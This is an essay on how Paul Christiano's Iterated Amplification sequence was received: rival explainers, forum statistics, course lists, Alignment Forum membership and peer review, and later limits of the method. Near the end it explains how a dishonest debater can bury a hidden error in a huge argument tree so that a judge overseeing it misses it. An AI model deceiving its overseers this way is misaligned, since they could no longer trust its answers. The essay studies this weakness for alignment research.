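Her most useful changes were to the definitions. To explain intent alignment, she imagined an AI that has to paint a wall for a user who wants it blue. The AI's final goal should be to paint the wall the colour the user wants, with painting it blue only a means to that end. She distinguished this from four other things people might call alignment: trying to paint the wall blue for its own sake, actually doing what the user wants, trying to do what is morally right, and actually doing what is morally right. She also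 warned that Christiano and MIRI used "corrigibility" differently. MIRI wanted a property that researchers could formalise and verify, while Christiano meant something broader and less formal about an AI's intentions.

Christiano reviewed roughly the first third to half of the guide, and Nguyen printed his comments next to her text. Several of them correct substantial misunderstandings:

- Nguyen wrote that iterated amplification should prevent catastrophic mistakes. Christiano said that it was meant only to prevent intentional catastrophic actions.
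- She described it as a safe version of self-play, in which an AI learns by playing against itself. Christiano wanted a safe alternative to deep learning more generally, and noted that MuZero, another DeepMind program, uses a similar loop for single-player games.
- She imagined one AI improving itself for anything from seconds to millennia. Christiano expected many separate systems with narrower abilities, and said that the rounds would take exactly as long as ordinary training.
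- She reported his earlier view that a corrigible AI must also be intent-aligned. He replied that he did not really think this was true, "though I may well have said it".

Nguyen did not say which of these ideas came from the sequence, but a careful reader could have got some of them there. The sequence includes an essay called "Learning with catastrophes" and another on preventing rare but disastrous failures. Its main example of a working loop is AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play. Christiano had corrected serious errors in Zhu's drafts before the sequence existed, and he was doing the same for Nguyen more than a year after it began.

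The person who chose the guide for LessWrong's curated selection thought that seeing Nguyen's interpretation beside Christiano's corrections was more helpful than reading an account that was right from the start. Other readers were still confused. When one could not see how corrigibility and intent alignment differ, someone else gave the example of a user who wants an agent to act independently and resist later changes, perhaps so that other people can predict its behaviour. An agent that respected this wish would be intent-aligned but not corrigible.

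A third reader asked where to find Christiano's current views on corrigibility, and Nguyen did not have a good answer. She had often learned more about changes in his thinking from passing remarks than from his essays on the subject. The sequence had brought his main essays together, but by 2020 readers again had to look through comment threads to find out what he believed.

### Rafael Harth's guide

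In a reply under his own guide, Harth wrote that he had found every existing explanation of iterated amplification confusing, though he said the sequence might suit people who think more like Christiano. He had written most of the guide before Nguyen's came out, and he also hoped it would lead readers to his own research on breaking questions into smaller ones.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* (Harth, 2020) started with outer alignment. For example, an AI trained to predict the next word has an objective that does not include being useful or friendly. The guide then turned to decisions whose results may take years to appear, such as economic ones. Somebody has to judge these decisions sooner, and since a person may not be capable enough, the AI has to help judge them during its own training.

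This gave his readers a reason for the method before they saw any of its parts. He left out the steering problem and approval-directed agents, and introduced HCH only after working through two rounds of training:

| | Christiano | Nguyen | Harth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening problem | Using human-level abilities to write a useful program | Powerful AI systems that make poorly understood mistakes | Training objectives that do not capture what people want |
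| Main step before the method | An agent that acts on its overseer's approval | Intent alignment and corrigibility | The need for AI to help in its own training |
| Place of HCH | Before the training method | After the general method and AlphaGo Zero | After two rounds of training |

In Harth's example, a person called Hannah trains a series of models to answer questions and uses each one to help train the next. If the eighth model can answer questions up to a certain difficulty, Hannah has to break a harder question into parts that it can handle and combine its answers. Progress may stop at that level if no suitable breakdown exists or she cannot find one. The sequence also covers the assumption that she can, in the post from Ought's talk and the essay on capability amplification, but Harth made it much more prominent.

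He also described debate, a related proposal in which two copies of an AI argue before a human judge. One copy challenges a single step in the other's argument, and they argue about smaller and smaller parts of that step until the judge can settle the question. The judge only has to recognise a valid breakdown, whereas in iterated amplification Hannah has to find one. Because the sequence covered both methods, readers could see this weakness more easily.

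One commenter, adamShimi, was not sure anybody needed another explanation, and asked Harth to tell readers why they should choose his. David Althaus replied that he had read or skimmed all the others Harth listed, including the sequence, and thought Harth's was the best. Another reader found the guide helpful but had not realised from it that iterated amplification and HCH are different. Harth had explained that an unlimited HCH tree could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, while a model trained to imitate such a tree could not, because it has far less time to compute.

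## Did the sequence make the agenda more visible?

The sequence gave Christiano's agenda a prominent place on the new forum, and for years the forum recommended the sequence to beginners. There is much less evidence that it brought the agenda a wider audience. The public pages of LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum show votes and comments but not how many people read a post. Other possible evidence includes the texts that courses assigned and those that later writers cited or linked to.

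### Comments on two sites

In October 2025, the forum's contents page for Christiano's sequence showed 147 comments across 23 entries. Nearly three-quarters were on three posts: "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" had 73, where a few researchers had argued at length about the definition, "Thoughts on reward engineering" had 19, and "AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification" had 16. Six entries had one comment each, and six had none: "An unaligned benchmark", "Approval-directed bootstrapping", "Humans Consulting HCH", "Benign model-free RL", "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" and "Meta-execution".

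These figures leave out LessWrong comments that no member promoted to the forum, while LessWrong's count for a post includes them along with the forum comments. "Humans Consulting HCH" has no comments on the forum and nine on LessWrong.

| Post | Comments on the forum | Comments on LessWrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying "AI Alignment" | 73 | 84 |
| Thoughts on reward engineering | 19 | 30 |
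| AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification | 16 | 23 |
| Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance | 8 | 12 |
| Iterated Distillation and Amplification | 7 | 14 |
| The Steering Problem | 2 | 12 |
| Approval-directed agents | 2 | 10 |
| Humans Consulting HCH | 0 | 9 |

The LessWrong figures come from a February 2026 copy of the site's index of posts about Christiano's proposal and from the archive page of LessWrong (2018) for 6–15 November. Together they cover 20 of the 23 entries. Those 20 have 236 comments on LessWrong and 140 on the forum, so about two in five of the LessWrong comments are not on the forum. Of the 20, only "Approval-directed bootstrapping" has no comments on either site.

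The argument about the definition stood out even on LessWrong. The archive page lists 50 posts from those ten days, and none of the others has more than 21 comments. But the argument was between a few people who already knew the agenda well, so its length is weak evidence of how many others had heard of it.

LessWrong users had also discussed iterated amplification a good deal before the sequence existed. The index has eleven posts from March to September 2018, with 247 comments, slightly more than the 236 under the 20 sequence entries. Most of the earlier comments are under Zhu's FAQ, a critique by Yudkowsky, and Christiano's "Prize for probable problems". For the same months of 2019, after the sequence had finished, the index has only three posts, with 20 comments.

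This comparison is rough. The index omits five of the sequence's own entries, and Christiano's prize probably increased the discussion in 2018. If the sequence explained the agenda well, readers might also have had fewer questions. Still, the quiet spring and summer that followed count against the idea that the sequence set off a burst of public discussion. Activity in the index picks up again in 2020, with nine posts, several of them about a related proposal called debate.

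### What karma can and cannot measure

The scores give a similar picture. On LessWrong, the best-known pieces about the agenda from before the launch have well over twice the karma of the sequence's preface or Cotra's overview, and so does Nguyen's later guide:

| Post | Date on LessWrong | Karma | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" | May 2018 | 124 | 54 |
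| Zhu, "Paul's research agenda FAQ" | July 2018 | 128 | 74 |
| Christiano, preface to the sequence | November 2018 | 44 | 8 |
| Cotra, "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" | November 2018 | 48 | 14 |
| Hubinger, "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" | May 2020 | 220 | 37 |
| Nguyen, "My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda" | August 2020 | 120 | 20 |
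| Harth, "A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate" | November 2020 | 75 | 12 |

The preface did reasonably well for its week, tying for twelfth among the 50 posts in the November archive. The full text of *Embedded Agency*, from the sequence by MIRI's researchers, has 209 karma. Christiano's older essay "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", which Shah included in his own sequence, *Value Learning*, has 71 on that sequence's LessWrong page. That is more than any of the 20 entries in Christiano's sequence for which figures are available.

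Karma also falls over the sequence, from an average of about 41 points on LessWrong for the first ten of those 20 entries to about 28 for the last ten. Some readers may have given up, or the later, more technical posts may have appealed to fewer people. "Benign model-free RL", which Christiano recommended as the general outline of his method, has the lowest score of the 20 on LessWrong and the lowest of all 23 on the forum.

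The posts' scores are a poor measure of how many people read them. Only users with an account can vote, downvotes cancel upvotes, and most readers never vote. Much of the sequence was old material, so people who had read an essay on Medium years earlier had little reason to open it again. The 20 entries have a combined score of 692 points, but the same people may have voted on many of them.

The scores are also running totals that don't show when people voted. An April 2025 copy of the index of posts about Christiano's proposal shows Cotra's overview with 47 points, and ten months later it had 48. Scores like these will barely reflect later interest in the agenda.

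Karma can be a poor measure of readership. Issue 31 of the *Alignment Newsletter* went to 689 email subscribers but has only 17 points and no comments on LessWrong. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah, who wrote the newsletter, said that apart from one colleague he talked to frequently, people commented on its content only about once every three or four weeks. He was not sure why. "Meta-execution" has no comments on the forum, but it could also have had many readers.

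### How newcomers found the sequence

Some people heard about the launch without hearing about Christiano. MIRI (2018) pointed readers to *Embedded Agency* when it announced the launch. A week later, *EA Newsletter November 6, 2018* reported that the forum had launched.

The *Alignment Newsletter* gave the sequence much more attention. Shah (2018) announced the forum in *Alignment Newsletter #31* on 5 November and said he would probably highlight every post in the three launch sequences, because they were meant to teach some of the field's key ideas. So he gave each sequence its own category, summarised the new posts there, and asked subscribers to treat them all as highlights.

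The newsletter had 889 subscribers by April 2019. Just over half of them (about 450) typically opened an issue, and 10 to 15 per cent (90 to 130) clicked on any of its links, of which there were usually dozens. Many more people probably read Shah's summaries of Christiano's essays than reached the essays from the newsletter. Shah wanted the longer summaries to be good enough that most readers would not need the originals.

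He estimated that even if most researchers in AI safety, strategy and policy subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. To find out who the others were, he looked up 25 random subscribers. Four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk, two were AI researchers sympathetic to it, and six were researchers with no obvious public interest in the subject. Short summaries of iterated amplification therefore probably reached people through the newsletter who would never have visited the forum, though nobody knows how many read them.

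When *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* was published, the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers, but only about 39 per cent (roughly 950 people) opened a typical issue and 4 per cent (roughly 100) clicked on a link. The number of readers had doubled since 2019, but the number who clicked through to a source had hardly changed.

The forum also directed newcomers to the sequence. In 2021, around the forum's third birthday, its guide for new readers recommended four introductory sequences: *Embedded Agency*, *Iterated Amplification*, *Value Learning* and Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. This was a strong endorsement, since the guide suggested little else to read. One person who became interested in alignment in late 2021 commented that the guide was the first place they had found clear advice, and that they had taken it quite literally. They started with the illustrated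 version of *Embedded Agency* because it was listed first, and found it a confusing introduction. For a while they knew of nothing else important to read beyond the four sequences.

*Iterated Amplification* was second on the list, so some people who followed the guide must have reached it. The same commenter suggested adding a link to an organised course. Another later said the section had become even more outdated, partly because Christiano's work by then went far beyond iterated amplification. In June 2026, the sequence was still in the AI Alignment Forum's *The Library*, alongside newer ones.

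### Single posts in course reading lists

A course can keep an agenda visible long after the discussion under the original posts has stopped. The best-known reading course in the field was AGI Safety Fundamentals. Richard Ngo wrote its curriculum, *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, for people with a wide range of backgrounds, who could study alone or in a discussion group. One edition devoted its fifth week to "Decomposing tasks for outer alignment", a more general name for the subject of amplification.

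Course organisers tended to use single posts from the sequence. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from a Cambridge student group's syllabus, includes "Prosaic AI alignment" as optional reading for the first week. The post appears under the question of what artificial general intelligence is and how people might build it, so students read it for Christiano's forecast about present-day methods. In the sequence, it helps set up the problem that amplification is supposed to solve.

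Students in the AI Safety Fundamentals courses could also listen to the October 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues on the courses' audio feed. For a teacher planning a week of a course, a single paper with an abstract and experiments is more convenient than 22 posts that repeat some of their explanations.

Later reading lists place iterated amplification under scalable oversight, a broad term for ways to supervise AI on work that people find hard to judge. The optional resources in *Unit 4* of a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, include an explainer on iterated distillation and amplification, Hubinger's overview of 11 proposals and an item called "Factored cognition". Stuhlmüller's post in the sequence has the same title, but Ought used the term for its research in general, so BlueDot may have meant something else. MAIA, a student group at MIT, lists BlueDot's 2025 introduction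 to scalable oversight as core reading. MAIA also recommends a complete LessWrong sequence on AI control, a different approach that assumes the AI may be working against its developers.

These examples are too few to show how many courses assigned all of *Iterated Amplification*, but they suggest that students could learn the main idea from a course without knowing that the sequence existed. Christiano had said that most of the posts should stand on their own, which made them easier to use separately.

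### The October paper and the interview

OpenAI published another new account of iterated amplification before the sequence appeared. On 22 October, a week before the forum opened, it announced the paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei with a short explanation for people who worked in machine learning. The explanation began with the training signal, which tells a system how well it is doing, and presented amplification as a way to build one for tasks too large for a person to judge, such as designing a transit system.

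The paper also reported experiments, which the essays did not. The researchers chose five tasks that a computer can solve directly, such as finding the shortest path between two points on a graph, and trained a system without giving it the correct answers. It could learn only from small steps, such as joining two short paths into a longer one. A simple algorithm replaced the person who would normally break up the questions. On all five tasks, the system did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. This was modest evidence for the method, because the researchers already knew how to divide the problems, but it gave other machine learning researchers a result they could examine and cite.

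In the same month, Christiano reached a different audience through a long interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers with a large social impact. *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions* covers much more than his training method, including arms races, science fiction and how to protect one's finances against automation. He explained amplification in a few sentences. The host, Robert Wiblin, asked listeners to share the episode with anyone they knew who worked near AI or machine learning. The show notes referred listeners to Christiano's blog for more on the method and also listed his blog post "Prosaic AI alignment". Listeners could therefore read about the agenda in some detail without using the forum.

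### Which version did later writers cite?

In November 2018, while the sequence was still in its early parts, DeepMind researchers published a research agenda, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted to learn what a user intends from the user's feedback and then train an agent to achieve it. For tasks too complex for people to evaluate alone, they proposed training other agents to help. The LessWrong post *New safety research agenda* says that one can think of this as "an instance of iterated amplification". A commenter replied that the paper cited iterated amplification too, and wondered whether the researchers were proposing anything new.

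So DeepMind, a leading laboratory, was already connecting its agenda with Christiano's in November 2018. The sequence can hardly have caused this, because Christiano's preface had appeared only on 10 November and the forum did not publish Cotra's overview, the first post in "The scheme", until 30 November. The DeepMind researchers must have learned about the method earlier, whether from the blog, the October paper or conversations with people working on it.

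*Iterated Amplification and Debate* (Askell, 2019), a set of slides on the Future of Life Institute's website in February 2019, begins with the claim that human feedback does not scale. Askell presented this as a problem with the training signal, as OpenAI's paper had the previous October. Christiano's sequence instead opens with Hugh and the black boxes. The slides' resemblance to the paper suggests that its version was useful to people giving talks, though a speaker could easily have read both the paper and the sequence.

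LessWrong lists seven later posts and comments, from November 2018 to April 2025, that link to the sequence's own copy of *The steering problem*. One is an issue of the *Alignment Newsletter*, two are comments, and two are copies of the same post on different sites. Seven links is not many for an essay that was supposed to introduce the problem. But the count covers only LessWrong and the EA Forum, and an author who learned about the agenda from the sequence might well cite the October paper instead, since one of the posts points to it.

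### An autumn with too many causes

The interview, OpenAI's announcement, the forum's launch and the preface all came within about six weeks, and many of the same people would have noticed several of them. If interest in iterated amplification rose that winter, the timing alone cannot show which of them caused it. The quiet months on LessWrong in 2019 don't show that the sequence failed either, because discussion might have declined even further without it. Separating the causes would take visitor records or a survey of what researchers had read first. The closest available evidence is Pace's recollection, and he gave the sequence only part of the credit.

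The newsletter's growth is a small example of how misleading the dates can be. It gained 36 subscribers between issues 30 and 31, when the forum launched, compared with between none and 25 in a normal week. Shah attributed the increase to a blog post that Rosie Campbell published on 29 October, the day the forum opened, listing her favourite newsletters.

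## Did the forum become the research hub its founders planned?

The AI Alignment Forum became busier than its first users had predicted, and theoretical work in particular tended to appear there. But newcomers found it harder to join than the founders had hoped, and an attempt at organised peer review stayed small. In 2026 a group of researchers started a journal to provide the kind of review they thought the forum lacked.

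### Posts and comments per day

In the beta survey, the developers asked people how much they expected to write. The 34 respondents' predictions added up to 0.99 posts and 3.2 comments a day, or about 11 posts and 34 comments a year per person. The developers promised, with a winking face, to report in a year on how accurate everyone had been.

Shortly before the forum's third birthday, the team gave some totals in its guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*. Several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018. If these figures date from the middle of August 2021, the daily rates are roughly as follows:

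| | Respondents' forecast | Actual rate, counting from the launch | Actual rate, counting from the July 2018 beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts a day | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Comments a day | 3.2 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Activity on the forum was well above the forecast, but the comparison is not quite fair because the forecast covered 34 people and the totals cover everyone. If "several hundred" contributors means at least 200, they wrote an average of ten posts or fewer in almost three years, while the survey respondents had expected to write about that many every year. The extra activity therefore probably came from more writers, and the respondents may well have written less than they predicted.

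Imported posts may also inflate the totals. The team did not say whether it had excluded posts brought over from MIRI's old forum and LessWrong. Imports probably explain part of the difference between forecast and result, but not all of it. To explain all of it, they would have to make up about 1,000 of the 2,000 posts and some 5,700 of the 9,000 comments. MIRI's forum was almost four years old at the launch, so it would have needed about five posts a week to supply that many posts by itself, which seems a lot for such a small site.

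An outside count suggests a rate below two posts a day. For *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the forum, some of them dated before the launch. Even if all of them had appeared between the launch and the paper's submission in June 2022, the rate would be about 1.6 a day. The researchers may have missed some posts or stopped collecting some months before submission, or the forum's team may have rounded its total up.

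### Whose hub?

Kirchner and colleagues also collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their preprints. Forum posts outnumbered these papers by three to one, but this ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the research, since a post can be a few paragraphs long or simply link to a paper.

Theoretical research tended to appear on the forum and applied research on arXiv, and a few authors dominated. The beta users had wanted almost as much machine learning research as theory, so in this respect the forum stayed closer to MIRI's old site than they had asked for.

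The forum did bring in people from different organisations. In 2021 the team listed members from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded. Representatives of the major research organisations also sat on an independent board that oversaw important decisions. But a list of members' employers is only weak evidence that members from different organisations talked to each other.

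One commenter in a discussion about the forum thought it had failed to attract a broader group of participants. The commenter wrote that such people might feel comfortable taking part but didn't see the value in it. The only argument the commenter thought likely to persuade them was that if they stayed away, others would judge their work by "MIRI-rationalist standards" and newcomers would misunderstand it.

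The team also hoped the forum would serve as the field's archive and library. Someone compiling a dataset of alignment research began collecting Christiano's blog posts separately, but stopped after finding the essays already on the forum. This is a small sign that republishing them had worked, though the compiler remembered checking only a handful of the essays, and the sequence was not a complete collection of his posts.

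People who survey the field by reading its papers can still miss work posted on the forum. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database built with Anthropic's AI model Claude, initially left out LessWrong, the forum and blogs. Work on adding them started later.

### Getting in

The developers had planned to add members slowly, but for a time no one paid active attention to adding them or to promoting posts and comments from LessWrong. A moderator admitted this in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, probably in 2019, after a user complained that the application form gave applicants little idea of the standard they had to reach. The moderator called the lapse a "transition period" and offered to take on the work.

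The moderator later went through some old applications and approved three or four people. One new member asked why they had been accepted, because others wanted to know what membership required. The moderator said people could get in by writing good LessWrong comments that members promoted, by already being known for good alignment work, or by attending an event whose participants the team thought should have membership. The last two routes favour people who already have connections in the field.

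In 2021, Peter Hase made a more detailed complaint. Hase, a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs, had applied three times through the website and never received a reply. Meanwhile, he was writing a long review of interpretability research with Owen Shen, who was already a member, and Shen published it from his own account. Hase was listed as co-author but could not answer comments on it. Shen then asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator said that it had not, and that no one on the team was responsible for admitting people.

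In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, Hase argued that this was bad for the field as well as for him. Many academics already considered long-term AI safety a fringe subject. He expected them to react badly when they learned that they could take part only by posting on a site about rationality and hoping somebody would promote their work. He also thought that getting a safety paper into an AI conference and discussing it there had been easier than getting his review onto the forum.

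A member of the LessWrong team apologised and explained how the system was supposed to work. The team did not answer applications but kept them to inform its next round of invitations, which went only to people with a long record of good alignment research. It thought of members as curators because they could promote other people's work, and most people with posts on the forum were not members. A good comment on LessWrong would usually reach the forum within a day. Hase could also have contacted the team through the site's chat button, where it normally replied within 24 hours.

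The team member also defended the high bar. Before the launch, researchers had told the developers almost unanimously that they would not join an open forum because discussion on such sites was so poor. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular participants, and sharing LessWrong's software and readers had kept this one alive. The team was too small to review and give feedback on every submission, which it estimated would take two or three people working full time.

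The team had considered Hase and decided that he did not yet meet the standard. The team member conceded that the team might have a blind spot about interpretability, which the moderators had followed less closely because researchers could publish it more easily in ordinary computer science venues. This fits the pattern that Kirchner and colleagues found, since a forum whose moderators know theory best will probably admit more theorists.

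Existing members were confused too. Rohin Shah had not realised that posting on LessWrong counted as submitting work to the forum. He said people were using "closed" to mean both hard for the public to read and hard for the public to contribute to. Alignment research was much easier to read than most academic discussion, and after hearing the explanation he thought it was also easier to contribute to, though he did not expect academics to see it that way. Another member had promoted a few comments but never anyone else's post, and was surprised that the team thought of members as curators. A team member replied that a few people did almost all of the promoting.

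Someone who had helped design the membership system concluded that it was not working. The designers had kept the standards for membership high, which made them hard to explain, and had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible. But it clearly mattered to outsiders. Logged-out visitors saw a comment box under forum posts, but if they typed a comment and then signed in without being members, the box and their text disappeared. The team called this a bug and promised to fix it.

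By August 2021 the team had changed the rules so that non-members could submit posts and comments directly to the forum. They would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection, and the submission would appear on LessWrong in the meantime. Hase had argued for a one-sentence reason in the discussion, so his complaint probably had some influence. Full membership remained as hard to get as before. The team put the number of members at 50 to 100, the same as at the launch, and warned that even people doing very good alignment work professionally might not qualify.

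The new procedure did not end the complaints. *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, posted on the EA Forum, describes messaging the team through the site, talking to a moderator who stopped replying, emailing the team without success, and finally commenting in an open thread. This is one person's account, without the moderators' side. Another contributor found that some of their LessWrong writing had ended up on the forum, apparently at random, and worried that readers would take it as representative of their alignment work. They wanted either more control over what appeared or to have none of their writing there.

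Staff time was a recurring problem. When readers pointed out that the guide's reading list for beginners was out of date, the team agreed and offered to use a replacement paragraph if someone sent one. Kirchner and colleagues thought the field was still difficult for newcomers in 2022, because researchers shared ideas across several kinds of media to move quickly, and this made it hard for young researchers to see what was going on.

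### A trial of peer review

The forum published members' posts immediately, but its founders had also hoped for better peer review than a journal's.

In February 2021, adamShimi asked forum users which posts deserved a proper review (*Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*). Shimi, Collman and Perret collaborated on the project, which they described in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* as a way to get a better idea of what peer review for alignment would look like.

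*Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”* set out its reviewers' questions about reviewing alignment research. The post they reviewed was about what people could do with a trillion times more computing power (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). The reviewers wanted to know how much useful feedback people were failing to give simply because they did not see reviewing as part of their job. They also asked whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how much their approaches differed, and what sort of review would help most.

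One reader asked whether the reviewers got authors' permission first. Academic reviews are usually private, and the prospect of a public one might discourage people from writing. The reply was that anyone who publishes on an open forum should value a thoughtful public review, but that notifying authors in advance would be a good idea. There was also some interest in a service for more polished work, where authors could request a review and get a tag showing that the post had passed.

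One commenter was unenthusiastic about extending LessWrong's annual review of older posts to the forum. The commenter thought that people on both sites rarely engaged with the details of what they read, and that typical users did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper in the field.

The three reviewers completed at least two reviews. Their review of the computing post attracted 21 comments, but the project apparently did not become a permanent part of the forum. In *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the LessWrong team later described it as "a round of in-depth peer review" led by Shimi.

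### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for work that needs closer assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference. They thought online forums avoid the slowness of academic publishing but generally give up "quality certification and institutional legitimacy". Trends and hype could also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong papers.

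Riedel and MacKinlay were more specific in April, when they published their plans for the Alignment Journal. They wrote that some work on the Alignment Forum receives deep scrutiny, but all except the most popular work often gets no thorough expert review. Universities treat such reviewing as informal, so experts get little credit for the time they spend on it. Riedel and MacKinlay had a journal to promote, but Shimi and his colleagues had started from a similar concern five years earlier.

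Their main remedy is to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, and an excellent review would double that sum. They would get another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline. One reviewer would also earn $300 for writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished in two weeks and including the abstract, would earn $1,500.

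Riedel and MacKinlay had tried offering reviewers smaller payments for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. The first reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer authors after the conference. When Riedel and MacKinlay described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of it, so the trial is only weak evidence that payment helps.

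The journal is meant to supplement the forum. The editors plan to announce submissions there, among other places, so that researchers can volunteer to review papers that interest them. They also want the review process to work more like a private forum discussion, with quick exchanges between authors and reviewers. Every submission must already be on a standard preprint site such as arXiv, so a forum post alone would not qualify.

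The Alignment Journal's scope is also much narrower than the forum's. Its editors want theorems, impossibility results and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", supported by experiments where these help. They will normally reject surveys without deep synthesis and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, so researchers will still need somewhere else to put rough ideas. One LessWrong reader of *An Alignment Journal* thought the journal's name was misleading, because much of the foundational work it covers is about AI safety in general.

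Several people from the forum's early years are involved. Christiano is on the advisory board, as is Geoffrey Irving, who previously led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Vanessa Kosoy, who had questioned Christiano's definition of alignment in the comments on his sequence, is one of the senior editors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research.

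In early September 2026, the journal was beginning to invite selected authors to submit papers. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

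## Is iterated amplification still pursued, and how should the sequence be read now?

In 2021 a newcomer found the sequence through the forum's beginners' guide and enjoyed the first few essays, then noticed that many of them dated from 2018. An article that Christiano had published in March 2021, probably *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), made it sound as though he had found problems with iterated amplification and moved on. The newcomer asked about this under the preface, in a thread titled *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that’s being pursued?*

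Christiano replied on 2 November 2021 (the date comes from the lists of incoming links under two posts he cited). He still thought iterated amplification was a plausible way to train superhuman AI systems, but he said that nobody had fully worked it out and that every specific version was unsatisfactory in some way. He named limits on the knowledge the method can draw out of a model and on the size of the question trees it can use. He had written about some of these issues before 2018 but did not know then whether they would require a fundamental change or only adjustments.

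Christiano also objected to the word "paradigm", since he regarded iterated amplification as one training strategy among several. His way of working stayed the same. He would propose a strategy that seemed to avert catastrophe in every case found so far, then look for a new case in which it failed, so finding limits was the purpose of the research. In *AMA*, a public question session in April 2021, he explained that he had left OpenAI largely to do more of this conceptual and theoretical work.

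### Knowledge that questions cannot reach

The first limit is that a model may learn things it cannot be relied on to report. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Researchers there train a model on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the planets' positions accurately. It may have learned something equivalent to the laws of motion, but it outputs only positions. The researchers can check these by looking at the sky. If they also train the model to explain the motion, they have nothing to check the explanation against, so they may end up rewarding whatever sounds convincing.

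Christiano called such knowledge "inaccessible information". Amplification relies on reasoning that people can spell out, but some knowledge doesn't rest on a chain of reasons a person could follow. For instance, an experienced programmer may sense that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, but be able to say little more than that such feelings have usually been right. A model trained on vastly more code could have many such intuitions. A team of assistants that works only by explicit reasoning might never arrive at them, and then the next agent would not learn them either.

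This matters because a less cautious developer could train an AI directly for results and let it use everything it knows. Christiano compared the cautious developer to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured outcomes and would therefore use up whatever it failed to measure, including its customers' goodwill. He concluded that neither amplification nor debate alone was likely to solve alignment at every level of capability, but in the same essay he called iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy then available for scaling up.

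### Question trees with a hidden mistake

The second limit came from experiments on debate, the related method that Harth covered in his guide. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an equally competent opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong.

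Barnes and Christiano illustrated the trick with RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody has factored, though a standard test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and claims separately that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number. They did not think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from an honest proof. The honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart.

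They also gave a version in formal logic that shows how the problem grows. The dishonest debater splits a false claim into two supporting claims, exactly one of which is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Splitting both again gives four claims, still with only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one. After twenty rounds there are more than a million, and a judge who checks 100 finds it about once in ten thousand attempts. Almost every claim the judge checks is true, as in an honest argument.

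When a reader asked what this meant for iterated amplification, someone, evidently Barnes, replied that the equivalent is a breakdown containing questions the model cannot answer. A tree that uses such a breakdown and reaches a wrong answer can look the same as a sound one unless somebody unpacks the whole tree. Barnes planned a separate post on the subject, but a later reader could not find it.

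The earlier hope was that an overseer could check a few well-chosen branches of a tree of any size and trust the rest. This depended on debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know where the mistake was. With limited debaters, Barnes and Christiano thought one could essentially trust only conclusions the debaters had the resources to verify. Christiano's reply to the newcomer applies this to amplification. The tree can still be far larger than the overseer could handle alone, but the model's ability now limits the tree's size.

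### Imitative generalization

Christiano told the newcomer that these problems had motivated imitative generalization, which is meant to give people access to what a model has learned from data. Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with photographs of dogs. People who don't know the breeds have a set of labelled photos in which every husky is standing on snow, and they want to label a second set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network could fit the first set perfectly by learning that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and would then fail on the second.

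The method instead searches for written instructions, z, that a person could use to label the photos. It looks for the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the photos. The sum measures how well the instructions explain the labelled photos, also as judged by a person. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and the rule about white pixels explain the labels equally well, so the first term determines which scores higher. If a person finds the description of the dog, say, a thousand times more plausible, the pixel rule could score higher only by making the labels more than a thousand times more probable.

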